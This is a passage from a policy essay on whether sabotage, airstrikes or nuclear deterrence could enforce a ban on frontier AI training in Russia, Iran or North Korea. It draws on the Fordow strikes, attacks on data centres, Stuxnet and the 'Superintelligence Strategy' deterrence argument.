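Rock protects the chips, but the water pipes, transformers and power lines still have to come to the surface. An attacker who can't destroy the chips can keep breaking that equipment. Regular checkpoints would limit the lost work, but the attacks could still cause long delays. If they closed the site for six months of every year, the 900-day run would take about five years. The chips would be the worst loss, because replacing all 32,000 would take 20 months at the rate of the Indian shipments to Russia.

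Attacks would also have to come before training finished. Once the developer has copied the weights somewhere else, destroying the data centre leaves the model intact.

### What happened to Iran's hidden sites

Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant in secret, inside a mountain near Qom. The United States, Britain and France exposed the plant in 2009, before it had enriched any uranium, but nobody bombed it for another 16 years. During Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, American aircraft dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz. An early US intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the delay was closer to two years. After the strikes, international inspectors could not account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

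Fordow was easier to protect than an AI site would be, because its centrifuges need far less electricity and cooling than 32,000 chips. The United States had to use its largest bunker-busting bombs against it. The missing uranium is the closest parallel to a copy of a model's weights, which would be much easier to move.

Israel attacked and killed nuclear scientists in that war, and said it had also struck the headquarters of SPND, the defence research organisation that it accuses of working on nuclear weapons. An Iranian missile wrecked laboratories at the Weizmann Institute, one of Israel's leading research centres.

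The second war began on 28 February 2026 with joint American and Israeli airstrikes. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose 2021 directive had started Iran's national AI strategy, according to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*. A project relying on his protection would have lost it that day. Iran's internet blackouts have left large gaps in what outsiders know about its wartime AI capabilities, and it isn't publicly known how much computing equipment the strikes destroyed or whether that included the national GPU farm. Recorded Future describes low-level fighting since then and a high risk of a return to full war, so Iran could hardly guarantee a project 900 days without attack.

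Iran also attacked data centres itself. Epoch AI reports that Iran hit Oracle and Amazon sites in the Gulf states, disrupting Amazon's services, and that the Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale site under construction for OpenAI. None of the sites Iran hit was an AI data centre. But Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked commercial data centres within eight months, so a government that bombed one to stop a forbidden training run would not be breaking a taboo.

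### Would the threat of sabotage keep hosts in line?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states could restrain one another's AI projects by threatening to wreck them. A state that feared a rival was about to dominate it through AI might first secretly sabotage the rival's training runs and, if that failed, bomb its data centres. If every government expected this, none would try to race ahead. The paper names the idea after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

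Their argument concerns rivals that all have AI projects to lose. A halt would remove most of that symmetry, because the coalition would have stopped its own frontier training. Sabotage would then serve to enforce the treaty, much like the last resort in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The host could still retaliate against other things the coalition valued, as Iran did in the Gulf.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think the proposal could slow AI development without much cooperation, but they rate the risk of war as high and doubt that the arrangement would be stable. They say it works only while states can see and reach one another's projects, which requires security that keeps out terrorists and thieves but not rival governments. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, so they have a competing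 plan to promote. Their point about visibility still holds, and it limits how much sabotage could help enforce a treaty. The draft's ban starts at a run that 320 H100s can finish in 90 days, and states can't bomb a site they can't find. The threat would work, if at all, against the larger sites in the table.

Even when governments find a site, they may misjudge it. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because it believed the plant was involved in making nerve gas, but the evidence turned out to be weak. A data centre is harder to judge from outside than a factory, because the same chips can train a frontier model or answer customers' questions. Yandex's sites did both, so an attack aimed only at the 4 MW of training machines would also have stopped its taxi and payment services.

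Covert sabotage is less likely to cause escalation than an open attack, and a haven would be unusually exposed to it. Israel sold Hezbollah booby-trapped pagers through front companies, and thousands of them exploded in Lebanon in September 2024. A project that bought its servers from strangers in Hong Kong could not be sure who had prepared them. Tampering could also do damage without violence. A few thousand chips that made occasional arithmetic errors could ruin months of training before anyone found the cause.

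Isolation gives some protection. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried a similar attack on North Korea's nuclear programme and failed, because the country was so cut off that the worm never reached the right machines. But North Korea would have to import tens of thousands of chips for a frontier training run, and each shipment could be sabotaged.

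### Do nuclear weapons protect a host?

Ukraine attacked four of Russia's best-known data centres in a week, even though Russia has more than 5,000 nuclear warheads. Iran also fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2025 despite Israel's undeclared nuclear arsenal. Both attackers were already at war and under attack themselves.

As with hosts, a threat deters an attacker only if attacking makes punishment much more likely than holding back would. Russia was bombing Ukrainian data centres before Ukraine hit a Russian one, so Ukraine had little to gain from restraint. Only a nuclear attack would have been a worse punishment, and it was hard to believe that Russia would launch one over a few burnt-out server halls. Doing so would have harmed Russia far more than losing the data centres, not least by damaging its relations with China.

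The United States, by contrast, is not at war with Russia, and openly bombing a site near Moscow would risk a nuclear exchange. An American president would have to believe that the training run was nearly as dangerous as that. Some people who favour a halt believe this because they expect advanced AI to kill everyone. But a government with uncertain intelligence about one data centre would probably try everything else first.

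The United States could also leave the attack to someone else. In 2025 it reportedly gave Ukraine intelligence for strikes on Russian oil refineries, and it could do the same for a strike on a data centre. Nuclear weapons therefore do little to protect a Russian haven while the war in Ukraine lasts. A peace agreement would make the haven much safer, because Ukraine would then have something to lose by attacking.

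North Korea has perhaps 50 warheads, but it seems to have been hard to attack even before it had them. In 1994, years before North Korea's first nuclear test, the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. It held back partly because North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria that North Korea had helped to build, modelled on the one at Yongbyon. No foreign power has bombed Yongbyon or any other North Korean weapons site the way Israel and the United States bombed Iran's.

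A 1961 treaty also commits China to help North Korea if another state attacks it, and North Korea's 2024 treaty with Russia contains a similar promise. China might not honour its commitment over an AI site that broke an agreement China had signed, but an attacker could not count on China staying out, and would still have to consider North Korea's artillery and warheads.

North Korea is the safest of the three from bombing, but it is also the least able to build a project large enough to be a target. A coalition that discovered a large training site there would probably have to rely on Chinese pressure instead of bombing. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and in two wars its enemies were able to strike almost anywhere they chose. Russia has the most to shelter, but for now it also has a neighbour willing to attack it.
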